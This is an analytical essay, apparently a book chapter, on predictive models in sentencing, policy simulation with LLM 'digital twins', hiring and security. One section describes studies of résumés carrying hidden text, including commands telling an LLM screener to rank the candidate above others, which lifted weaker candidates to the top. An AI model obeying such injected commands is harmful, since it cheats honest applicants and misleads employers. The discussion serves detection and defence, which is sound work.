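The evidence is strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to replace a tested formula with intuition. It does not justify using a secret formula with 137 questions when two facts predict as well. A court can inspect a two-fact formula, and a defendant can check whether the clerk counted his convictions correctly.

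### Judges with a score in hand

A judge usually sees the score and then decides, so the outcome does not depend only on the score's accuracy and fairness. Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that the judges changed their sentences at first but then relied on the scores less, and that crime did not fall detectably. If the judges had followed the recommendations strictly, far fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young people would have received relatively longer sentences.

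The judges were free to overrule the scores, and they did so in two consistent ways. They gave defendants under 23 sentences almost 30 percent shorter than those of older defendants at the same risk level. This is defensible, because many people regard youth as a reason for mercy even though it raises the risk. They also gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than those of white defendants with the same score, which is much harder to defend.

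A Kentucky law made pretrial risk assessment mandatory, but missed court dates and pretrial crime went up. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute such failures largely to using arrest as the outcome. Rural defendants had been about 8 percentage points more likely to stay in jail before trial than those in cities and suburbs, but the gap later closed and then reversed, partly because rural areas responded more to the law. These regional differences suggest that much depended on how judges used the same information.

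People also use their own beliefs to fill in what a score leaves out. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that hiding sex or race from a prediction can widen the gap between groups in the final decisions. If a decision-maker wrongly believes that women do worse, a score averaged over both sexes doesn't correct that belief, and the decision-maker still applies it when judging women.

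In one study, people estimated test-takers' performance in mathematics from their age, sex and education, after seeing the average result of similar test-takers. Participants rated women lower than men when that average combined the sexes, but not when it was separate for each sex. The women had actually done better. The results are preliminary, and participants mostly misunderstood how education relates to performance for each sex, rather than rating women below men with the same profile. Still, an employer who removes sex from a score and then shows managers the score alongside applicants' names may end up with more bias than before.

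A court or company that lets people overrule a risk score has to check the final decisions as well as the scores. It can ask for a written reason whenever someone departs from a score, and later compare those cases with the ones where they followed it. If the overruled scores were right, or the departures favour one group at equal risk, the fault lies with the people making the decisions, and a fairer score will not correct it.

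## Setting policy from averages and from simulated people

A policy maker can often work with averages, but a rule may not affect everyone in the same way. Suppose a government enrols workers in a pension by default. Out of every 100 workers, 80 have money to spare, and the rule leaves them 4 euros a week better off. The other 20 have credit card debts that grow while their contributions go into the pension, and they end up 6 euros a week worse off. The average effect is

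0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2

The government could truthfully announce an average gain of 2 euros, although no worker gains exactly 2 euros and one in five loses money. The average also depends on how many workers have such debts. It is zero in a town where 40 percent have them, and negative in a poorer town. A pilot in a prosperous town would make the rule look good for the whole country.

An ordinary trial will not reveal the split. Each worker is either enrolled or not, so researchers can observe the difference between the two groups' averages but not the rule's effect on any one person. The uneven effects do make outcomes vary more among the enrolled workers, but only slightly. If workers' weekly finances have a standard deviation of 20 euros, enrolment raises it to about 20.4. A trial with 1,600 workers on each side would usually detect the average gain of 2 euros, but detecting the extra spread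 would take about 20,000 on each side. So researchers have to decide which groups to compare.

### Home energy reports

Some American utilities send households a report that compares their electricity use with their neighbours' and with their own past use. *Energy Conservation "Nudges" and Environmentalist Ideology* (2010), by the economists Costa and Kahn, studies a randomised trial of such reports in a California county. According to Scientific American, they linked utility data from 80,000 homes to voter registration and donation records.

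According to the first version of the paper, the reports could backfire. It predicted that a Democratic household that paid for renewable electricity, gave to environmental groups and lived among other liberals would cut its use by 3 percent, while a Republican household that did none of these things would increase its use by 1 percent. In a county made up only of these two kinds of household, all using the same amount of electricity, the reports would stop saving electricity overall once three quarters of the households were the Republican kind. Costa and Kahn warned in VoxEU's *Energy conservation nudges and ideology* that what works on average in the county they studied may not work in Lubbock, Texas.

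The revised version is more cautious. In the summary, Costa and Kahn say that the reports were two to four times more effective with liberals than with conservatives, and that conservatives were more likely to opt out and to say they disliked the reports. That wording implies that conservatives also saved a little, so the safer reading is that the reports worked weakly for them. The backfire is a prediction for one extreme type of household, so policy makers should not repeat it as an established fact about Republicans.

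The trial randomly assigned the reports but not the households' politics, so conservatives' weaker response may reflect other differences, such as in their homes or incomes. Legal Planet's *Appeals to conserve energy may backfire with conservatives* (2010) notes that the effect also depended on whether a home used gas or electricity. This matters if a utility plans to rewrite the reports to appeal to conservatives, because that will help only if politics is the reason for the weak response. A utility that only wants to send the reports where they work can ignore the question.

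### Testing for uneven effects before adoption

The standard method is to run a randomised trial, record which group each person belongs to, and fit

Y = b0 + b1T + b2G + b3TG

Y is the outcome, T is 1 for people who get the policy and 0 for the rest, and G is 1 for members of the group that might be harmed. The policy's effect is b1 + b3 for that group and b1 for everyone else. In the pension example, b1 is 4 and b3 is −10. Psychologists use the same equation to check a test for differential prediction, with the test score in place of T.

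Estimates for small groups are imprecise. A trial just large enough to detect an average gain of 2 euros measures that gain to within about 1.4 euros. For a group that makes up a fifth of the participants, the margin is about 3.1 euros. The trial would almost certainly detect a loss of 6 euros in that group, but would detect a loss of 2 euros only about one time in four. The government can fix this by recruiting more indebted workers than their share of the population and weighting the results to match the population, as the military did for its aptitude test norms.

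The researchers should also name the groups before they see any results. If they check 20 groups in which the policy has no special effect, they can expect one false alarm at the usual 5 percent significance level. An effect found in a group only through a later search needs a second trial to confirm it. For the pension rule, debtors belong on the original list because there is an obvious reason the rule might hurt them.

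All this takes thousands of volunteers and possibly years. A language model can simulate 10,000 debtors in an afternoon, which explains much of the interest in simulated respondents.

### How Centaur predicts choices

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt so far to predict many kinds of human choices with one model. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes how Marcel Binz and his colleagues built it. Its training data contained 10 million choices from 160 experiments, with tasks such as playing slot machines with different payouts, memorising words and steering a spaceship in search of treasure. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next.

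They then took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, added 0.15 percent more parameters, and trained only the new ones. The training counted only errors in predicting participants' choices, so Centaur learned to predict the choices and not the wording of the instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

To test the model, the researchers trained it on 90 percent of the participants and had it predict the choices of the other 10 percent. They scored it by the average of

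−ln( probability the model gave to the choice the person made )

Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, unmodified Llama 0.58 and psychologists' task-specific models 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when the researchers changed the story of a game from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third slot machine.

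Centaur makes most of these predictions after reading the same person's earlier choices. In two experiments where the researchers withheld those choices, it did only about as well as the specialised models. A policy maker has no earlier choices to supply, because nobody has lived under the new rule yet. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether Centaur behaves like a person when it has to produce every choice itself.

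In one of their tasks, one of two options pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. People notice after a few rounds and switch. A model that repeats the last choice will predict most rounds correctly, because people rarely switch, but it will never adapt when it plays the task on its own. Centaur had some of this problem. It predicted single choices better than Llama did, but its own play adapted less after the swap, and in some runs it chose the same option to the end.

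In a second task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this, although Binz and his colleagues had reported human-like exploration on the same task. The two teams measured different features of play, so both results may be right. But a policy maker cannot assume that a simulated population will adjust to a new rule as real people do.

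*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested Centaur on four tasks with the instructions removed or replaced by an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than the specialised models did. When given only the earlier choices, it beat them on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues and does not understand the instructions. The order to choose J is weak evidence for this, because the participants never received it, so ignoring it makes predictions of their choices more accurate. The result with only earlier choices is more worrying, because Centaur can evidently score well without a description of the task, and a description is all that a policy maker can provide. Centaur did perform best with the full text. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris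 Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says that the research programme "is not refuted" but that the burden of proof has shifted.

### What outside psychologists said

Psychologists disagreed about Centaur from the start. In the New York Times, Zimmer (2025) quotes Russ Poldrack of Stanford, who called it "pretty impressive", and Olivia Guest of Radboud University, who called prediction "a red herring" because the model has no theory of cognition behind it. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Guest's objection matters more to scientists than to a government, which could use an accurate forecast without knowing why it is accurate.

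In heise online's *AI model "Centaur" predicts human behavior*, Markus Langer of the University of Freiburg questions even whether an accuracy of 64 percent in some cases can be called good. That figure comes from one set of games in which the player predicts someone else's moves, so it isn't Centaur's general accuracy. It matches the 64 percent above only by coincidence. Langer and two other psychologists also say that the evidence covers laboratory and decision-making experiments and does not yet extend to complex everyday situations.

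The data come mostly from people in Western countries and don't include participants' age or social and economic position. Centaur therefore has no basis for predicting how a 60-year-old debtor differs from a student. In BBC Science Focus' *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, Binz himself says that the model eventually breaks down far from its training experiments and that users have to check it case by case.

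In the same article, Di Fu of the University of Surrey warns that such a model could be used outside science for "behavioural manipulation, targeted persuasion, or surveillance". Clemens Stachl of the University of St. Gallen told heise online he was certain that large technology companies already use similar models to predict what people will buy or watch. Those private models are probably the more pressing manipulation concern, because they learn from real purchases and viewing habits and outsiders cannot test them.

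### Digital twins of real people

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built to answer as one particular person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, which took nearly two and a half hours on average. They gave all of a person's answers to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. The twins and 1,784 of the real people answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes.

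Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
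| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model given all 500 or more answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629. Adding all the extra personal data to demographics raised accuracy by 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also improved the correlation, but only slightly. Of every 100 people whose real answer is in the upper half, about 56 would have a twin whose answer is also in the upper half, compared with 55 using demographics alone and 50 by chance.

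Peng and colleagues call one of the problems stereotyping. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed on average by 0.132 from those of the demographics-only versions, by 0.175 from the model's answers with no personal information, and by 0.252 from the real person's. So a twin that had read a person's 500 answers still answered more like a model given only the person's age, sex, education and politics than like the person. The comparison with real people exaggerates this somewhat, because answers from the same model share its tendencies and real people do not answer identically when asked twice. The lack of any gain in accuracy is better evidence that the twins made little use of what was individual about each person.

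The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, which Peng and colleagues call insufficient individuation. This is partly sensible when guessing about one person, because a good guess stays near the average when the evidence is weak. But a survey made up of such guesses understates how much people differ. If 80 percent of workers like a pension rule and the 20 percent it harms hate it, the twins may all come out mildly in favour, and the results would not show the opposition.

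The other three distortions affect policy in different ways:

- **Uneven accuracy.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate politics, so they are likely to be least reliable about the poorer citizens whom many policies concern.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted other people more than the real participants did and were more willing to pay taxes for health care. They also accepted hiring algorithms more readily, so an agency that consulted them about such software would overestimate public support.
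- **Too much rationality.** Twins often had perfect knowledge where people did not. They showed no default effect (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a newly designed test, but a strong one in a famous published version, probably because the model had absorbed the published result during training.

Better models may reduce these problems, but in the tests by Peng and colleagues, the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1, and a version built on Centaur did worse.

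Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found much the same with other models, most of them Chinese. Accuracy on 17 tasks from the same pool of participants was 68 to 72 percent, but the correlation across people between twins' answers and real answers to a single question was mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks it was no better than random. Correlations across one person's answers to different questions were much higher, because a model that can predict which statements nearly everybody agrees with will get each person's pattern roughly right. A vendor who reports only this second correlation has not shown that its twins capture differences between people. Even if they did, that would not show how a person reacts to a change, because differences between people need not match changes within one person (the problem of ergodicity).

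The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 biases that the real participants showed. In a scenario where about 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine, between 0.2 and 9.4 percent of the simulated twins refused it, depending on which of five models was used. A health ministry that planned a campaign around those twins would greatly underestimate how many people would refuse. Personal data helped when it was relevant to the task. In predicting answers to a personality questionnaire, twins given other answers closely related to personality did nearly as well as twins given all the data, and clearly better than twins given only demographics.

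### Simulated members of a group

Many users leave out the personal data and tell the model to answer as, for example, a blind person or a Black woman. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested this practice on four models in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in studies with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. They argue that two of the problems come from how language models are trained. Online text rarely states who wrote it, so a model learns what outsiders write about a group together with what members write about themselves. Its answers as a member can therefore sound more like an outsider's imitation. Training also rewards the most likely answer, so the model's answers vary less than those of real members.

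They add that dividing people by identity in the prompt can itself make differences between groups look fixed and natural. Changing the prompts and settings reduced the first two problems but did not remove them. The cautions about identity in hiring audits also apply here, because models can respond differently to a name than to an explicit label for the same group.

Policy makers are most tempted to simulate small minorities, because they are expensive to reach, while a large majority is easy to survey. The models portray these minorities least accurately, so policy makers risk relying on simulations where they work worst.

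### Why group averages come out better

Defenders of simulation point out that policy rarely needs one person's answer. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and her colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants under each condition and compared the simulated averages. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as well as pooled human forecasts did. In an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues put the correlation at 0.85. It stayed high for studies published after the model's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling published results.

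The digital twins' average answers, by contrast, missed the real averages by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten real people would come roughly as close. Simulations probably predict experimental results better because an experiment subtracts one average from another, so if simulated people are too trusting in both conditions, the error mostly cancels out. A simulation is therefore better at predicting which of two letters will persuade more people than at estimating how many people support a tax.

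Simulations still have three limits. First, the predicted sizes of effects are unreliable. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. If a programme is worth its cost only when it raises vaccination by at least 3 points, policymakers could approve it on a prediction of 4 points when the true effect is 2. Second, Bickley reports that predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Third, effects that vary between groups or conditions are harder to predict than average effects. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 percent of the interactions. The harm to the indebted workers is an interaction, the b3 in the regression.

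### Checks before relying on a simulation

A policy maker who is offered a simulated survey should first ask how accurately the same system predicted real people's answers to similar questions in the same country. The questions should be new, because a model can reproduce a famous result such as the default effect without being able to predict it in other settings. The supplier should also report the accuracy of the same model given only demographics and of a small real sample, because a figure such as 75 percent is hard to interpret without those comparisons.

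The supplier should also compare the spread of simulated answers with that of real answers, and report errors separately for each group the policy might hurt. If a group is small, someone has to interview its members. The policy maker should record the exact version of the model, because companies change and retire models without notice, after which nobody could repeat the analysis.

Simulated answers can also supplement real ones. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when this makes estimates more precise. A common form of the calculation is

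estimate = real average + λ × ( simulated average for everyone − simulated average for those interviewed )

The estimate starts from the average of the real interviews, and the simulation only corrects for chance differences between the people interviewed and the population. The analyst chooses λ, the weight on the simulation, from the data, and it falls towards zero when the simulation is poor. Biased simulated answers therefore do little damage, but answers that correlate weakly with real ones also add little. At the twins' correlation of about 0.20, interviewing 200 people and simulating the whole population is about as precise as interviewing 208 people.

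Current models save more when they are used earlier, to choose what to test. An agency with twenty drafts of a letter can have a model rank them and then test the top three on real households, including enough members of each vulnerable group to see whether any of the three does harm.

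## Protecting the system and the people it describes

A model that predicts well from honest answers can fail when applicants have a reason to answer dishonestly. Scammers can use predictions of people's behaviour against them, and the records behind a model are valuable to thieves. A defence against one of these threats can make another worse.

### Hidden text in résumés

Many employers use a language model to read résumés and rank applicants. Some applicants add text that the software reads but a human does not see. Security researchers call this prompt injection because the added text becomes part of the prompt, the input that tells the model what to do.

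*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how common this is in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment platform that took part in the study. The detector used rules to find text that would be invisible on the page, then a language model to judge whether that text looked like an attempt to influence the screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 percent.

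Zhang and colleagues call their one percent estimate a lower bound, but their own checks do not support that. On 62,029 of the résumés, they also ran a second detector and checked samples of the results by hand. They estimate that 683 of the 793 résumés the main detector flagged were real cases. The second detector added 41 more, for a total of 724, which is fewer than the main detector flagged. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both detectors had cleared, but a sample that small cannot rule out hidden text in up to 3 percent of the cleared résumés. One percent is a reasonable estimate, but the true share could be lower or higher.

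*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article from Duke University, reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, while their share of all résumés fell from about 1.5 to 1.0 percent. Both figures can be right only if the platform was handling roughly ten times as many résumés by the end of that period. In a second set of résumés going back to 2019, the share was 0.6 to 0.8 percent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 percent in late 2025. Employers therefore face more manipulated résumés than before, although a smaller proportion of applicants seem to be submitting them.

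More than 90 percent of the hidden text consisted of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, rather than commands to the model. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before language models commonly read résumés, so they were probably aiming at ordinary keyword searches. General-purpose detectors did badly because they mostly look for commands. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. Two detectors found seven and five of the 100. The third found 87 but also flagged nearly all the résumés without hidden text.

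### Whether the insertions work

The hireEZ data contain no hiring decisions, so they cannot show whether hidden text helped anyone. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented candidates in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They added a sentence to one or more of ten résumés for an IT support job, then had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank all ten. The sentence either praised the candidate or told the model to rate the candidate above everyone else, without adding any qualification.

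When all ten candidates were equally qualified and one résumé had an insertion, that candidate rose by about 4.2 places on average with DeepSeek. The largest possible average rise is 4.5, because candidates start in the middle of the ranking on average. With GPT-4o-mini, the candidate rose 0.6 places when the insertion was praise and 2.4 when it was the command.

In another test, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had only five years. When a less experienced candidate's résumé contained the command, DeepSeek ranked that candidate an average of 6.5 places higher. Even if DeepSeek had otherwise put these five candidates in the bottom five places, their average place would have been eighth, so the command moved them to or near the top. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which understates this result.

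The benefit faded as more candidates used the insertion, and was close to zero once about eight in ten did. Part of this is arithmetic. If k of ten equally good candidates all move to the top, then on average

gain for each of them = (10 − k) / 2 places

loss for each of the others = k / 2 places

With one manipulator, that candidate gains 4.5 places and each honest candidate loses half a place. With eight, each manipulator gains one place, but each of the two honest candidates loses four. As more candidates manipulate, each manipulator therefore gains less while each honest candidate loses more. Baxi and colleagues did not measure the honest candidates' losses.

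Hidden text helps most when few rivals use it, as is the case at the 1 percent rate that Zhang and colleagues found. But the experiment covered one job, ten résumés at a time and two models that are old by late 2026. Real systems also often sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before ranking it, and this step may discard a hidden command but keep a hidden list of skills.

The most direct defence is to compare the text a person would see on the page with the text the software extracts, and to score only the visible text. Checking all 200,000 résumés with the main detector would cost about $20. Rejecting everyone it flags would be a mistake, because about one flag in seven was a false alarm, such as a decorative element or a leftover watermark. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained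 hidden text. Scoring only the visible text removes any advantage from hidden text without punishing these applicants.

In the more recent data, Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged 1.29 percent of résumés from Asia, 1.23 percent from Europe and 1.01 percent from North America. An employer who distrusted applicants from Asia on this basis would wrongly suspect about 987 of every 1,000. Checking every applicant instead would cost a hundredth of a cent per résumé. The researchers warn against using the figures to prejudge anyone.

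Applicants can also raise their scores without hiding anything. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones despite lacking obvious information. The same algorithm also gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, so a rejected applicant might do better by submitting the same CV again.

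### Personality tests and chatbots

A language model can fill in a personality questionnaire as easily as it can write a CV, though applicants hardly need one for many questionnaires. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh), the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe taking a personality test while applying for a job at McDonald's. It asked whether phrases such as "enjoys overtime" described them, and they found it simple to guess which answers an employer would want. A chatbot would help more with questionnaires that make applicants choose between two equally flattering statements, because it could work out which trait the job advertisement calls for.

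There is little good evidence on how many applicants do this, partly because an answer copied from a chatbot looks like any other answer. The possible effect is easier to calculate, and it is larger when the pass mark is high. Suppose that 10 percent of applicants raise their scores by one standard deviation and the rest answer honestly. If the employer takes the top 10 percent, the fakers get about a third of the places. If it takes the top half, they get about 16 percent.

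An employer can repeat the test under supervision for the few applicants who reach the final stage, or give the questionnaire less weight than a structured interview. Games such as those made by pymetrics record behaviour, so applicants find it harder to pick a flattering answer, though they can still practise.

### Predicting who falls for a scam

Phishing is the use of fake messages to get people to reveal passwords or send money. A model that predicts who will fall for it could help an employer protect its staff or a criminal choose victims.

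*Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (Formisano, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 1,086 people, most of them Italian. Each person filled in a questionnaire, then judged whether each of ten emails was genuine or fraudulent. On average, they recognised 72 percent of the fraudulent ones.

The predictors were weak. Older people were better at spotting phishing, but the correlation with age was only 0.25, which means that about 58 of every 100 people in the older half would also be in the better-performing half, compared with 50 by chance. The correlation was 0.19 for computer knowledge and 0.13 for gender. Self-reported impulsivity, which the paper treats as part of the risk, had no significant correlation with performance. The true correlations may be somewhat stronger, because each person saw only a few fraudulent emails, so luck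 affected their scores. But the measure doesn't count genuine emails that people wrongly rejected, so someone who distrusted every message would have a perfect score.

The researchers then had a computer sort the participants into two clusters, based on one factor that mainly reflected age and experience and another that reflected traits such as openness and risk-taking. They named the clusters "High-Risk", which contained 71 percent of the participants, and "Aware". The High-Risk participants recognised 69 percent of the phishing emails, and the Aware participants recognised 78 percent.

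Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees applies these labels and classes 714 people as high-risk and 286 as aware. If everyone receives one phishing email, about 223 of the high-risk employees and 62 of the aware ones would think it was genuine. If the firm kept high-risk staff away from its payment system, it would shut out 491 people who would have recognised the email as phishing and give access to 62 who would not. Most of those shut out would be younger and newer to work, and they might miss promotions that depend on handling money.

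A correlation too weak for an employer to act on fairly can still be worth money to a criminal. Someone who sent the email only to the High-Risk cluster would fool about 31 percent of recipients, compared with 28 percent if they chose recipients at random. Across a million emails, that small gain means about 28,000 more victims, and the criminal loses almost nothing by being wrong about any one recipient. An employer's mistakes, by contrast, harm the particular people it misjudges.

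Labels also present a changing state as a fixed trait. *Human Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity* (Papatsaroucha, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies from 2017 to 2025 and distinguishes stable characteristics from temporary conditions such as time pressure, interruptions and low alertness. In its scheme, age and education influence how a vulnerability appears but are mostly not vulnerabilities themselves.

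For example, people in the phishing data who had worked more hours before the test did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16. This is probably because people with jobs tend to be older and more experienced than students. It does not mean that an employee becomes more careful towards the end of a long shift.

An employer can avoid group labels by sending harmless test emails to all staff and offering training to those who click. It can also protect everyone equally, for example by requiring a second person to approve large payments.

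### Using biases against attackers

Defenders have tried the same idea against attackers. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funds a programme called ReSCIND (Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defences) to find ways to use attackers' cognitive biases to slow them down. GAMBiT (Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats) is one of its projects.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which 61 people with hacking skills each spent two days attacking a simulated company network. The network had 38 machines, 13 of them on the route to the valuable data. For 41 participants, the researchers planted "triggers", each meant to set off a particular bias. One was a note, apparently left by an earlier intruder, that mentioned login details the participant could use at once. The researchers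 expected participants to see the alternative, a slower but more reliable method, as a loss of time. The other 20 participants attacked the same network without triggers.

Participants who faced triggers did not get as far into the network. The later trigger group sent 50 percent of its commands to machines on the route, compared with 68 percent for the control group. The triggers also produced more security alerts, which would make an intruder easier to catch. But the difference in progress was barely significant, most participants never got past the second of twelve stages, and the groups worked in different months. Some triggers, including a set of misleadingly named administrator accounts, had no clear effect on behaviour.

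The results are decent evidence that decoys waste an attacker's time, but weaker evidence that biases explain why, because the control group had no decoys. An intruder who tries a password found in a note may be behaving sensibly rather than showing a bias. A better test would compare a decoy designed around a bias with an equally believable one that wasn't designed that way.

Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, compared 33 attackers from the same experiments who had taken four psychological tests. Scores on all four tests were significantly related to the techniques the attackers used. For example, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of reflective thinking moved between machines 2.3 times as often, relative to how often they scanned the network. Whether a participant had faced triggers made no significant difference to the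 choice of techniques.

The evidence for these links is weaker than it looks. The counts of techniques varied 3.64 times as much as the statistical model assumed. The model therefore understates its margins of error, which makes the significance tests less conservative, although Kim and colleagues write that it makes them more so. The usual rough correction multiplies those margins by √3.64, or about 1.9. After that, none of the 12 specific links they report is significant, and only two of the four tests still predict techniques overall. A security team should not yet choose its defences based on a guess about an intruder's personality, and it does not need to, because a decoy can work on average without anyone knowing who the attacker is.

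### The Paradox.ai breach

Carroll and Curry's application to McDonald's led them to a security flaw in McHire, the recruiting platform used by about 90 percent of the chain's franchisees. On McHire, a chatbot called Olivia, made by Paradox.ai, collects applicants' details and gives them the personality test. According to ian.sh, the researchers found a login page for Paradox.ai staff and got in by entering "123456" as both the username and the password.

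The account belonged to a test restaurant and contained nothing valuable, but the system did not check whether a logged-in user had the right to see a particular applicant's record. The researchers could therefore view records from other restaurants, which contained applicants' names, email addresses, phone numbers and answers. They reported the problem to both companies on 30 June 2025. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had fixed everything.

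The researchers put the number of exposed applicants at more than 64 million, close to the serial number of their own test application. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox.ai replied that most of the records were chats containing no candidate's personal data. The researchers had downloaded seven records, five of which contained such data, and the company says that nobody else used the account, which had been idle since 2019. Both statements can be true, because the researchers describe what an intruder could have accessed, while the company describes what anyone did access. It is less clear whether an intruder could have accessed personality test results. Communications of the ACM, citing news reports, includes them in the exposed data, but the researchers' own list does not mention them.

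Paradox.ai also said that its other clients were not affected. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's device in Vietnam that same June. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large clients, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. The company said that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required a stronger form of login since 2020. Krebs on Security did not report that anyone had used these passwords to steal applicants' data. But Paradox.ai had passed two security audits in 2019, and its later security tests had missed the "123456" account. An employer should therefore not rely on a vendor's certificates alone.

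A vendor that serves many employers concentrates this risk, much as a shared screening model can reject the same person everywhere. *FBI probes cyberattack tied to third party jobs portal* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen a large amount of sensitive data from the FBI's jobs portal. The FBI is investigating. *FBI probes cyberattack tied to third-party jobs portal* (Geller, 2026) treats the case as an example of the risk of using outside suppliers. In December, *Federal cyberattack disrupts military hiring, exposes export files* (Wilson, 2026) reported that an AI-assisted breach in Canada had disrupted military recruitment and exposed the records of 4,600 people and organisations.

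Applicants cannot change their personality or test history the way they can change a stolen password, so the safest thing a vendor can do with these records is delete them.

### What differential privacy does not hide

Information can also leak without a break-in. Suppose a firm announces that 14 of its 300 employees have a disability, and a week later, after one person has left, that the figure is 13 of 299. Neither figure identifies anyone on its own, but anyone who sees both and knows who left can work out that this person has a disability.

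Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this kind of leak. It requires that for any two sets of data that differ by one person's record, and for every possible result,

probability of the result with the record ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without it

and the same with the two sets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including a person's record can make any result at most 10.5 percent more likely. For counts, a common method is to add random noise, which stays within 3/ε of zero about 95 percent of the time. With ε at 0.1, the firm's two figures could each be off by 30, and nobody could tell whether the person who left had a disability. The protection weakens with every question the firm answers about the same data.

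Differential privacy protects people only from harm that comes from including their data. Dwork (2011) illustrates this limit in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* with a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen even if she had not taken part, because the insurer relies on the finding and on knowing that she smokes. The finding might also help Mary by persuading her to stop smoking.

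*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) concludes that a study has not leaked a person's information if its results would be almost the same without that person's data. This is a sensible definition for someone deciding whether it is safe to join a study, but it does not protect people whom others judge by the results. A scammer could use a differentially private model of phishing victims to target young people who were never in the study. Similarly, a neural network that infers personality from photographs can be applied to people who were not in its training data. In such cases, people cannot protect themselves by refusing to share their data, because other people's data are enough.

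Protection against group inferences has to come from limits on how models are used, because adding enough noise to hide the group pattern would make the model useless for everyone, including doctors who want to warn smokers. An employer can decide not to infer health or personality from unrelated facts, and a vendor can restrict who may query its model and how often.

### Audits need the data that thieves want

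Auditors cannot calculate an impact ratio without knowing applicants' race or sex, and they cannot check whether a test underrates autistic people without knowing who is autistic. For security, a vendor should not hold any of this data. If McHire had stored race and diagnoses for its audits, the faulty login could have exposed those too. But the study of four million pymetrics applications was possible only because the company had kept the records.

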